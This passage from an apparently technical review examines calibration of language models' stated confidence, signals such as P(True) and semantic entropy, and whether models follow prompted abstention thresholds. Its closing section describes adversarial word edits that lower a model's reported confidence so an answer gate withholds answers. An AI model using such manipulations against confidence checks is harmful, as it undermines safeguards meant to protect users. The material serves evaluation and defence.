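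Recalibration removed the overconfidence but left little information about individual answers. Llama's AURC was 0.75, compared with 0.81 for a random ranking and 0.49 for a perfect one. An answer gate needs more information than that. If the recalibrated figures are right, answers with at least 75% confidence score at least 0.40 on average, and no group of answers averages below zero. With a BAS of 0.024, at most about 6% of answers could therefore clear a threshold of 0.75, so the gate would be safe because it would block nearly all answers.

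The amount of data needed supports the same conclusion. With ten questions with known answers, ECE for GPT-oss-120b was 23.9%. It fell to 6.3% with 50 questions and was only slightly lower, at 6.0%, with 1,000. Estimating average accuracy takes few questions, but learning which confidence levels are reliable should take many more.

The same check makes the good results on MedQA less impressive. GPT-4o scored 0.70, the same as if it had reported 91.3% confidence on every question. Mistral Large gained the most over a constant report, scoring 0.51 instead of 0.41, while Phi-4 scored 0.39, below the 0.49 it would have got from a constant report. So the high scores on MedQA come mostly from medical knowledge, and anyone using BAS alone as a release gate could mistake that knowledge for an ability to judge when to abstain.

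Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, found the same limit in diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several passes instead of writing it word by word. When they swapped letters in mathematics problems, one model's accuracy fell from 56% to 37%, but its average confidence, computed from its word probabilities, stayed at about 98%. They measured ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Recalibration cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.610 to 0.133 but left AUROC unchanged at 0.575.

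### Are newer models better?

The models in this benchmark are older than those now in use, and newer measurements are more encouraging, at least on questions that the models find easy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of eleven models, most of them also from 2024 and 2025, found an average confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic questions and mostly underconfident on easy science questions, a pattern also seen in people.

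Michael and colleagues varied difficulty alone by asking models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true probability. On the hardest version, the models reported an average probability of 34%, while the true figure was 10%. Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely changed with difficulty. Models trained to reason at length adjusted much better, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

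If a model's confidence falls too little as questions get harder, recalibrating the model on easy questions will leave it overconfident on hard ones.

*ConfidenceBench* tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, a quarter of which only someone who had been in a particular place could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence. The worst score, 0.367, came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models tested.

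The near-tie with the volunteer makes the models' confidence reports look better than they are, because the Brier score here also depends on accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right, so it would have scored 0.143 by always reporting 82.7% confidence. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by always reporting 70.5%. Varying confidence from answer to answer halved the volunteer's score but cut Gemini's by little more than a quarter.

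In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026), Sánchez tested newer models on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both got 97.1% right, with average confidence of 97.9% and 89.3% respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro was just as confident as GPT-5.6 Sol but got only 84.3% right. Sánchez also had models search folders of financial documents. With irrelevant files mixed in, they got between 67.5% and 80.5% right, and Sánchez reports that their stated confidence was the same for right and wrong answers.

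*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that directly stated confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones very well on 99 trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash. These figures are imprecise because each model made only eight or nine errors. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning, between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

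On hard questions, models' stated confidence still differs widely from their accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and its leaderboard includes a calibration error based on stated confidence. When the test appeared, models got under 10% right, with calibration errors above 80 points. On the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the top entry gets 54.8% right with an error of 39 points, and the next gets 46.5% right with an error of 20. These errors are much smaller than the early ones, but still far too large for an answer gate to use stated confidence without recalibration.

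Two features of this test exaggerate overconfidence. Its makers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, and some of the official answers may be wrong. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* cites a 2025 investigation by FutureHouse, which suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. If a model is confident in a correct answer that is marked wrong, it appears overconfident. Meyer and colleagues saw this on a small scale. After they checked every apparent error by hand and dropped one disputed question, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 88% to 92%.

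The largest gap between confidence and success for a recent model comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed open conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. It expected to resolve 62% of the 87 that survived an audit, but resolved only nine (10%). Its confidence still helped distinguish the problems it would settle from those it wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled 4 of the 17 problems that it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. Forecasting success is harder than judging a finished answer, and nine successes are few. But the pattern is the reverse of the recalibrated Llama's, because the confidence levels were far too high while their ranking of the problems was useful, so recalibration could help.

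On an unfamiliar task, a model may not even be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models guessed authors' ages. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was slightly more confident when wrong.

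### Other signals of doubt

A developer has access to more than text, and four other signals compete with a directly stated number.

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability the model computed for its own words. Testers usually take the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer, exp[(1/T) × Σ ln pᵢ], where T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. This score measures confidence in the wording as well as in the fact, so a correct answer that the model could have phrased in many ways may score low.

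P(True) avoids part of that problem. The tester shows the model a finished answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability the model assigns to the word "true". A tester who can't see these probabilities can ask the model for a written number instead, as Meyer and colleagues did, which makes the method a form of self-reflection.

Agreement among repeated samples can be measured from the model's text output alone. The system answers the same question several times and counts how often the answers match. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers with the same meaning and calculating −Σ qⱼ ln qⱼ, where qⱼ is the share of samples in group j. If ten samples all mean 5 mg, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between 5 mg and 10 mg, it is 0.69.

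The last signal comes from a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it writes an answer. The developer collects answers already marked right or wrong and trains the classifier to tell them apart.

| Signal | Access required | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | Almost nothing, or one extra call for self-reflection |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the answer's words | Almost nothing |
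| P(True) | Probability of the word "true" | One short extra call |
| Repeated samples | Text | One full run per sample, plus comparing meanings for semantic entropy |
| Activation classifier | The model's internals and a set of graded answers | Almost nothing once fitted |

No confidence signal is best in every setting. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compared average token probability, P(True), semantic entropy and an activation classifier on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of factual questions. Token probability was the weakest. When each method had to withhold the same number of answers, 59% of those withheld using token probability were wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy. When semantic entropy and the classifier were set to show the same share of answers, 31.3% and 31.5% of the answers shown were wrong,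 respectively. The classifier needs much less computation, since semantic entropy requires several complete answers to every question.

For the diffusion model with garbled input, Yadav and colleagues raised AUROC from 0.575 to 0.665 with an activation classifier fitted on 200 examples. Agreement with one extra sample gave 0.711, and agreement with ten gave 0.842. Averaging the classifier's score with agreement on one extra sample gave 0.754. The classifier needed no extra answers, so its improvement shows that the model's activations already held information about correctness that its confidence left out.

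Meyer and colleagues found the opposite ordering on trivia. Agreement among three extra samples had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5, far below that of either model's stated confidence. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra samples repeated the mistake. Sampling detects errors that vary between attempts, such as arithmetic slips, but not a false belief that the model repeats every time. Three samples also allow only four levels of agreement.

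How well P(True) works depends heavily on the model. Meyer and colleagues' written version ranked Sonnet's answers slightly better than direct confidence did, but it ranked DeepSeek's slightly worse. For the very small Llama-3.2-1B, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.52 for P(True) on one question set, barely better than chance, and 0.77 for semantic entropy. Neither was much use on another set. In the conversations tested by *Not One Belief* (2026), P(True) ranked correct answers well and hardly changed when the user asked again or agreed. This stability matters for an assistant that nurses question repeatedly, though deliberate attacks on these signals are a harder test.

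Companies can run activation classifiers. In *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) built one for a financial firm's customer support, to withhold doubtful answers. Using activations from a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B preserved accuracy and shortened response time.

If the medical company has access to the model's internals, it should therefore compare an activation classifier with stated confidence before it chooses an answer gate. Auditors could still submit questions and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Without seeing the signal behind them, though, they could not recompute the result at another threshold or check whether the signal is calibrated.

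### How later training changes confidence

Developers build a chat model by training a base model to predict text, then post-training it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automated graders prefer. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 find that post-training damages calibration, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that this can happen even while accuracy improves.

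*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five pairs of base and post-trained models on 22,267 factual questions, using token probabilities as confidence. The number of wrong answers with at least 95% confidence was 10 to 35 times higher after post-training. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows what an answer gate with a threshold of 0.95 would have done.

| Model | Coverage, base | Coverage, post-trained | Selective error rate, base | Selective error rate, post-trained |
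|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 25% | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 31% | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6% | 25% | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 8% | 24% | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13% | 40% | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Of the answers that the base models gave with at least 95% confidence, fewer than 5% were wrong, as that confidence level implies. After post-training, many more answers met the same threshold, and between a tenth and a quarter of them were wrong.

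The chat format explains only part of this. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the post-trained Mistral-7B still made 864 near-certain errors, compared with 1,630 in the chat format and 63 for the base model. They attribute the rest to changes in the model itself. Preference training rewards a model for widening the gap between the preferred answer and the alternatives, and the usual method doesn't stop the gap from growing when the model lacks the facts. Limiting the gap during training removed up to 35% of the near-certain errors.

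Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but 0.51 on post-trained ones, because post-trained models tend to repeat the same made-up answer. This conflicts with *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, where semantic entropy worked well on post-trained models of similar size. The choice of questions may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues describe resampling errors the models made with near certainty, where the samples are likely to agree, while the other study covered all questions and had the models reason before answering.

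Post-training may harm the calibration of a model's token probabilities more than that of its stated confidence, which is a separate measure. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. But according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, post-trained models state more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. A self-reflection prompt could therefore lower a model's stated confidence by attributing its draft to someone else.

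The reward used in further training seems to matter more than the further training itself. When Tan and colleagues rewarded a small model only for correct answers, it became more overconfident than under any of their other schemes. Two of those schemes, Brier-1 and Brier-log Hybrid, produced well-calibrated models. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* also trained its models purely for accuracy. Their accuracy rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, but Llama-3.1-8B's token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy often became worse at ranking its answers. An activation classifier refitted after the training kept its ranking ability much better.

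Developers can sometimes repair the calibration that reward training damages. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been through reward training and trained it further on examples of correct answers and of judging answers. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was then 0.034, compared with 0.135 for a version that received more reward training on the same data.

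All these experiments used fairly small open models, and the large developers don't publish comparable figures for the stages of their own training. But a developer can test the calibration of its own models before and after each stage.

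## Do models abstain when a stated threshold says they should?

An answer gate can be separate software, as in the medical example, or an instruction in the prompt. The instruction takes less effort because it doesn't require asking for confidence separately or recalibrating it, but it depends on the model following it.

### Stating the scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues, who argue that accuracy scores reward guessing, reworded their proposed instruction in 2026. The line after the question now reads "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and is followed by a statement that an abstention counts as 75% correct. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, which are the medical assistant's payoffs at a threshold of 0.75. The same decisions therefore maximise the expected score on both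 scales.

They tried the rule on four leading models of 2025, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gives their scores on the scale where an abstention earns 0:

| Model | Payoff per question, threshold 0.75 | Payoff per question, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
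| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |

A system that always abstained would have scored higher than all four models at both thresholds. Scores are much lower at 0.9 partly because the penalty for an error rises from 3 points to 9. But the losses still grow when scores are rescaled so that a right answer is always worth one point more than a wrong one. On that scale, Gemini's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.15 and Claude's from 0.05 to 0.10.

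The models could have gotten these scores by ignoring the rule or by following it while overconfident. The medical assistant with inflated confidence followed the rule exactly and still lost 0.70 points per question at a threshold of 0.9. To tell the two failures apart, a test has to record both the model's confidence and its decision.

### Penalties up to 100 points

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, recorded stated confidence and abstention for ten models, including GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Their prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "ABSTAIN", and a penalty for a wrong answer, which they varied up to 100 points. It also asked for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence. Answering breaks even with abstaining at 91% confidence when the penalty is 10 points, and at 99% when it is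 100. The prompt never mentioned a threshold, so the models had to work it out. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

Reported confidence and abstention rates changed little with the penalty for a wrong answer. Confidence should stay the same, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right, but models should abstain more as the penalty rises. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of about 68% on GPQA Diamond, far below the level at which answering breaks even, but kept answering. Its decisions to answer or abstain matched those implied by its reported confidence on about one question in 200.

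Wang and colleagues then added an instruction to use this confidence when deciding whether to abstain, and almost nothing changed. They conclude that the models have a deep-seated tendency to answer. But both prompts told the model to "Provide your best answer", which may also have discouraged abstaining.

Applying the threshold afterwards to the models' reported confidence worked better. These are some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, on the scale where right and wrong answers are one point apart:

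| Model | Model decides | Threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.78 | −0.46 |

All ten models improved, but none scored above zero, so always abstaining was still the better policy. Wang and colleagues argue that models' confidence often reflects their uncertainty, but that the models fail to act on it. On this test, though, the models' confidence was also poorly calibrated, with an ECE between 47 and 85 percentage points, and the researchers did not recalibrate it. Their account fits GPQA Diamond better, where most of the models were much better calibrated and the external threshold brought nine of the ten to within 0.06 points of zero.

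The external threshold can also lower a model's score, as it did slightly for GPT-5-nano on the school mathematics problems. Nearly all the model's answers were right, but its reported confidence averaged only 81%, so the threshold withheld many of them.

### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* seems to support the opposite conclusion. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave 1,000 SimpleQA questions four answer options each. GPT-4o first had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded the calibrated probability of its choice. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining, and warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

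GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence from the first round helped predict which ones. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, and each 10-point rise in confidence made abstention about 12 points less likely. Confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty. But abstaining brought little benefit, since accuracy was 69.1% on the questions GPT-4o chose to answer, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything.

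For the causal test, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could alter. They averaged its activations on 25 high-confidence questions and on 25 low-confidence questions, then subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. Adding this difference to the activations while the model processed 500 other questions should raise its confidence, and subtracting it should lower it. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions when its activations were unaltered. At the greatest strength, subtracting the difference raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and adding it lowered the rate to 7.0%.

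The experiment shows that something in these activations controls abstention, but it is less clear that this is confidence in the answer. To sort questions into high and low confidence, the researchers subtracted the probability of the abstention option from that of the best answer. The activation difference they added could therefore include a general tendency to answer. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the decision rule, but their measure of the shift also includes the probability of abstaining, which is close to the outcome they want to explain.

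The extra abstentions also removed about as many right answers as wrong ones. As the push moved from low to high confidence, coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The additional answers were therefore right about half the time, compared with 59.2% for those Gemma gave when it was most cautious.

### How models departed from the instructed threshold

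The DeepMind researchers also told the models to rate their confidence silently and abstain if it was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. Abstention rose with the threshold, as it should. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which answering and abstaining were equally likely was roughly

1.8 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percentage points. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a threshold equal to its confidence. GPT-4o at 80% confidence was already as likely to abstain as to answer when the stated threshold was only 46%. According to Moon, it abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. Picking one of the four options at random would be right 25% of the time, so no model had a good reason to abstain at that threshold.

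The other models departed from the rule by different amounts. Under the rule, one extra point of confidence should offset one point of threshold, but it offset 1.49 points for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma hardly responded to the original prompt, so the researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They also excluded a Llama model because it had abstained on only 4% of questions when first given the option. The results therefore describe models and prompts for which abstention was already common enough to study.

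The two studies are compatible. A model can withhold its less confident answers more often than its more confident ones, as the DeepMind team found, even if the penalty has little effect on how many answers it withholds, as Wang and colleagues found. The DeepMind prompt stated the threshold, spelled out the comparison and made abstaining one of the numbered options, while Wang and colleagues' prompt gave only a penalty. A test of compliance therefore has to vary the wording and the threshold separately.

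### The abstention line and the threshold

Moon did this with open models. The main experiment used four families with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three stages of post-training, for 12 versions in total. Moon also used eight other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The questions were short and factual, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which covers famous and obscure subjects.

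To follow a stated threshold, a model must be able to abstain, have a usable estimate of its probability of being correct, and compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon therefore checks how often a model abstains, which questions it answers, and whether its decisions change with the threshold.

For the first check, Moon added one line to Kalai and colleagues' rule: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 0.75, this raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Even with no scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. A developer who measured only abstention could easily mistake the line's effect for evidence that the model follows the threshold.

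In the second check, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered average abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line in place. Without the line, it lowered abstention by 5.5 points, so the models answered more often when the rule was stricter. The table gives abstention rates for some of the models.

| Model | No line, 0.5 | No line, 0.9 | With line, 0.5 | With line, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
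| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% | 8% | 92% | 94% |
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |

If a model already abstains on 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, its abstention rate can rise by at most 7 points at 0.9. Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B abstained far less often at 0.5, yet their rates rose by only about 3 points.

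A model could also follow the rule and still abstain at about the same rate at all three thresholds, if it gives nearly every answer less than a 50% chance of being right. With the line and a threshold of 0.5, the released OLMo 3 model abstained on 483 of 500 questions, and when it had to answer those questions, it was right only 32% of the time. But confidence that low would be unwarranted for the 12 versions as a group. When Moon applied a threshold of 0.5 to their recalibrated confidence, they could answer 46% of the questions on average and get 71% of those right.

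Some individual decisions are harder to justify because they are inconsistent across thresholds. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 0.5, it should also decline it at 0.75, because a probability below 0.5 is also below 0.75. Without the added line, the versions broke this pattern on 1.4% to 40.1% of the questions, and the released OLMo 3 model had the highest rate. Moon acknowledges that the stated threshold might change the model's belief about the answer, or that some reversals might be noise.

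Other changes to the prompt's wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold fixed at 0.75, average abstention was 24% when the prompt gave the rule as point penalties, and 35% and 10% in two paraphrases. Adding a request for a reply of a few words lowered it to 9%. Average abstention was 55% when the prompt permitted "I don't know" without mentioning a threshold. If the medical company raised the stated threshold from 0.75 to 0.9 for a stricter hospital, the assistant might not become more careful, while a request for shorter replies might make it much less careful.

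### When the prompt supplies the probability

Perhaps the models would apply the threshold if they knew how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed the 12 versions their own answers to 50 questions, told them the probability that each answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, for example, the model should give the answer under a threshold of 0.5 and abstain under 0.9, while at 95% it should give the answer under both.

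Moon measured how much less likely the models were to answer at a 90% threshold than at a 50% threshold when the rule called for a change, then subtracted the same difference for cases where it didn't. A model would score 1 if it complied exactly and 0 if it ignored the threshold. The average score was 0.037. The released OLMo 3 model came closer to compliance than most. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated probability of 55% when the threshold was 50%, but at only 68% when the threshold was 90%.

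Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 relied about as much on their own view of the answer as on the stated probability, so their low scores cannot be attributed solely to a failure to apply the threshold. The average score rose to 0.182 when the prompt described an unnamed quiz question instead of showing a real one. The models may therefore be somewhat better at comparing the stated probability with the threshold when they have no answer of their own.

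Larger models scored higher, including in all three families with two sizes. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, but they are the two models whose abstention rose by only about 3 points in the table above, so they could compare a supplied number with a threshold without doing the same for their own answers. The largest models tested had 32 billion parameters. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, so the small models' flat response may not carry over to them.

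### Which questions the models answer

For the third check, Moon compared the models' abstentions with those of a simple rule that withholds the same number of answers, choosing the ones with the lowest P(True). On average, the models withheld 6.8 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than the rule did. This result is fragile, because the difference ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more across individual versions. It also shrank to 1.3 when Moon used only questions on which the model's answer stayed the same between prompts.

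The result also depends on what counts as an abstention. Moon's grader, a language model, agreed with carefully checked labels on 97% of a random sample. A simpler rule, which looked for phrases such as "not sure" in the first sentence, agreed on 84%. It missed nearly all the abstentions from three of the four families, because they almost never announced them in the first sentence.

An average payoff can hide these differences. On 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, the released OLMo 3 model scored −0.36 at a threshold of 0.75, close to GPT-5's −0.31 on the original SimpleQA. OLMo 3 abstained on 88% of the questions and got all 24 of its answers wrong.

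A model can also earn a good payoff without complying with the threshold. Under the plain rule at 0.75, without the added line, OLMo 2 32B earned 0.33 points per question. But it abstained on 36% to 40% of the questions at all three thresholds, so its usual abstention rate happened to suit 0.75.

### Applying the threshold from outside

An external gate always applies the threshold, so its coverage can never rise as the threshold becomes stricter. Moon built one for the same 12 versions. Each model had to answer every question, and the gate showed an answer only if its recalibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold. Moon fitted the recalibration on four-fifths of the 500 questions and applied it to the remaining fifth, repeating this until it had covered every question. The table compares the gate with the prompt that contained the "I abstain" line. The payoffs are converted to the scale used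 for the medical assistant.

| Threshold | Coverage, prompt line | Coverage, external gate | Selective error rate, prompt line | Selective error rate, external gate | Payoff, prompt line | Payoff, external gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 18% | 29% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 16% | 18% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 19% | 11% | −0.05 | 0.01 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the external gate was clearly better for all 12 versions. Its advantage seems to come from answering more questions, because Moon found no clear difference in accuracy when both methods answered the same number. At 0.75, the difference could be due to chance. At 0.9, the gate scored slightly higher, but that difference would disappear if about three replies per version were graded differently. A perfect gate would score 0.47 at every threshold, so even the external gate achieved only a small part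 of the possible score at 0.75 and 0.9.

These results also overstate how well the gate would do on other kinds of questions, because its recalibration used questions like those in the test. When Moon fitted the recalibration on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the gate answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75 and did worse than always abstaining. It scored about 0.28 points per question below the prompt line. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the gate was overly cautious but still beat the prompt line at a threshold of 0.5. A given P(True) therefore seems to correspond to a lower share of right answers on PopQA than on TriviaQA.

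Recalibration was essential but did not need thousands of graded answers. For the released OLMo 3 model at a threshold of 0.75, a gate on raw P(True) lost 0.89 points per question. Recalibrating on 100 graded answers cut the loss to 0.04. With 200 answers, the gate gained 0.02, and with 2,540 it gained 0.04.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon also tried to teach the released OLMo 3 model to apply the threshold itself, by training it on 2,276 TriviaQA questions with stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model learned to answer when its recalibrated P(True) exceeded the stated threshold and to say "I don't know" otherwise. Moon then tested it at those two thresholds and at three others not used in training.

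| Stated threshold | In training? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 17% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 31% |
| 0.6 | No | 4% |
| 0.75 | No | 1% |
| 0.9 | Yes | 0% |

The model should answer the most questions at a threshold of 0.3, but it answered more at 0.5. At 0.75 it did no better than always abstaining. One reason may be that at 0.9 the training target was an answer for only 3.3% of questions, so the model had mostly learned to abstain at that threshold.

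A second version trained on thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 did better. Its coverage fell steadily as the threshold rose, and it earned positive payoffs at the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, but it still gained nothing at 0.75. Moon had also set a test in advance that the model's decisions at unseen thresholds should match the external gate at the same threshold better than the gate at a neighbouring one, and the model failed it. This version had 50% more training examples as well as more thresholds, and Moon trained it only once, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

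Both versions abstained much less often when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question. At a threshold of 0.75, the first version's coverage rose from 1% to more than 90%, and the second version's reached 93%. A developer could easily add such a request to a product after the release test without expecting it to affect the gate.

Training OLMo 3 to report better confidence and leaving the decision to abstain to an external gate also failed. Two of three training runs produced a model that reported 29% confidence in almost every answer. Qwen2.5-7B learned more from the same two kinds of training. At the unseen threshold of 0.75, training it to make the decision itself raised its payoff from −0.05 to 0.09, while an external gate on its trained confidence gave a payoff of 0.07. This was a single run on 500 questions, but it shows that the failure on OLMo 3 does not extend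 to every model. Moon also cites Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), who found that models each trained for one fixed penalty did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high. A company with a single threshold may therefore have more success with training than one that wants its customers to choose their own.

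## Can adversarial prompts change the confidence a model reports?

Moon's request for a short reply raised one model's coverage from 1% to more than 90% without any harmful intent. An attacker can choose wording specifically to change the reported confidence. In experiments, small edits to a question usually lower a model's confidence by a few points, while a plain statement about confidence can move it to almost any level.

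### Edits that lower confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, mainly tested two models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. They used 200 questions from each of three sets: MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), TruthfulQA (questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning). They asked for confidence in four ways:

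- Direct: the model gives an answer and a percentage.
- Reasoning first: the model thinks step by step, then gives both.
- Stepwise: the model also reports confidence in each step of its reasoning, and the tester combines the figures.
- Averaged: the model reasons and answers three times. The tester takes the most common answer and the average confidence.

The attacks replaced words with synonyms, added typos, or swapped and deleted words. Software chose the edits for their effect on the reported confidence and rejected any that scored below 80% on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. An edit can pass this check and still change the meaning, since deleting one word can reverse a medical question. Some of the changed answers may therefore be sensible replies to a different question.

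Replacing words with synonyms lowered average confidence by 5.8 percentage points, and a mix of replacing, swapping and deleting words lowered it by 7.6 points. The table shows the effect of the mix, averaged over the three question sets.

| Way of asking | Llama-3-8B, before | After | GPT-3.5, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 72.7% | 63.2% | 94.6% | 93.6% |
| Reasoning first | 89.4% | 83.4% | 94.6% | 92.2% |
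| Stepwise | 67.6% | 53.8% | 72.6% | 59.5% |
| Averaged | 88.3% | 76.7% | 95.2% | 91.6% |

The average drops look small because many questions were unaffected. With the mix of edits, confidence fell on 42.5% of the questions, and the average drop on those questions was 17.6 points. If the medical assistant's confidence in a draft fell from 80% to 62%, a gate set at 75% would withhold the draft. These attacks are therefore useful to someone who wants the assistant to answer less often, but not to someone who wants it to release a false claim.

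Stepwise confidence was the least inflated for GPT-3.5 and the easiest to lower. GPT-3.5's direct confidence hardly moved, but this is weak evidence that it was reliable, because a confidence score can resist attack simply by responding to very little. When Obadinma and Zhu removed the most important words from the questions one by one, average confidence changed by less than 15 points even with most of the question gone. They also tested GPT-3.5 on film reviews that other researchers had altered to make models misjudge them. Its accuracy fell from 100% to about 86%, while its average confidence fell by only two to five points.

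An attack can lower the confidence a model reports even when the model's answer stays the same. When the attack had to leave the answer unchanged, average confidence fell by 9.2 points for Llama and 5.0 for GPT-3.5, almost as much as the drops of 10.2 and 5.1 points without that requirement.

Asking for confidence in a different way didn't help much either. Models that chose from seven phrases, such as "very certain", were about as vulnerable as those that gave percentages. Asking for confidence in a separate step, without telling the model that the answer was its own, didn't consistently help.

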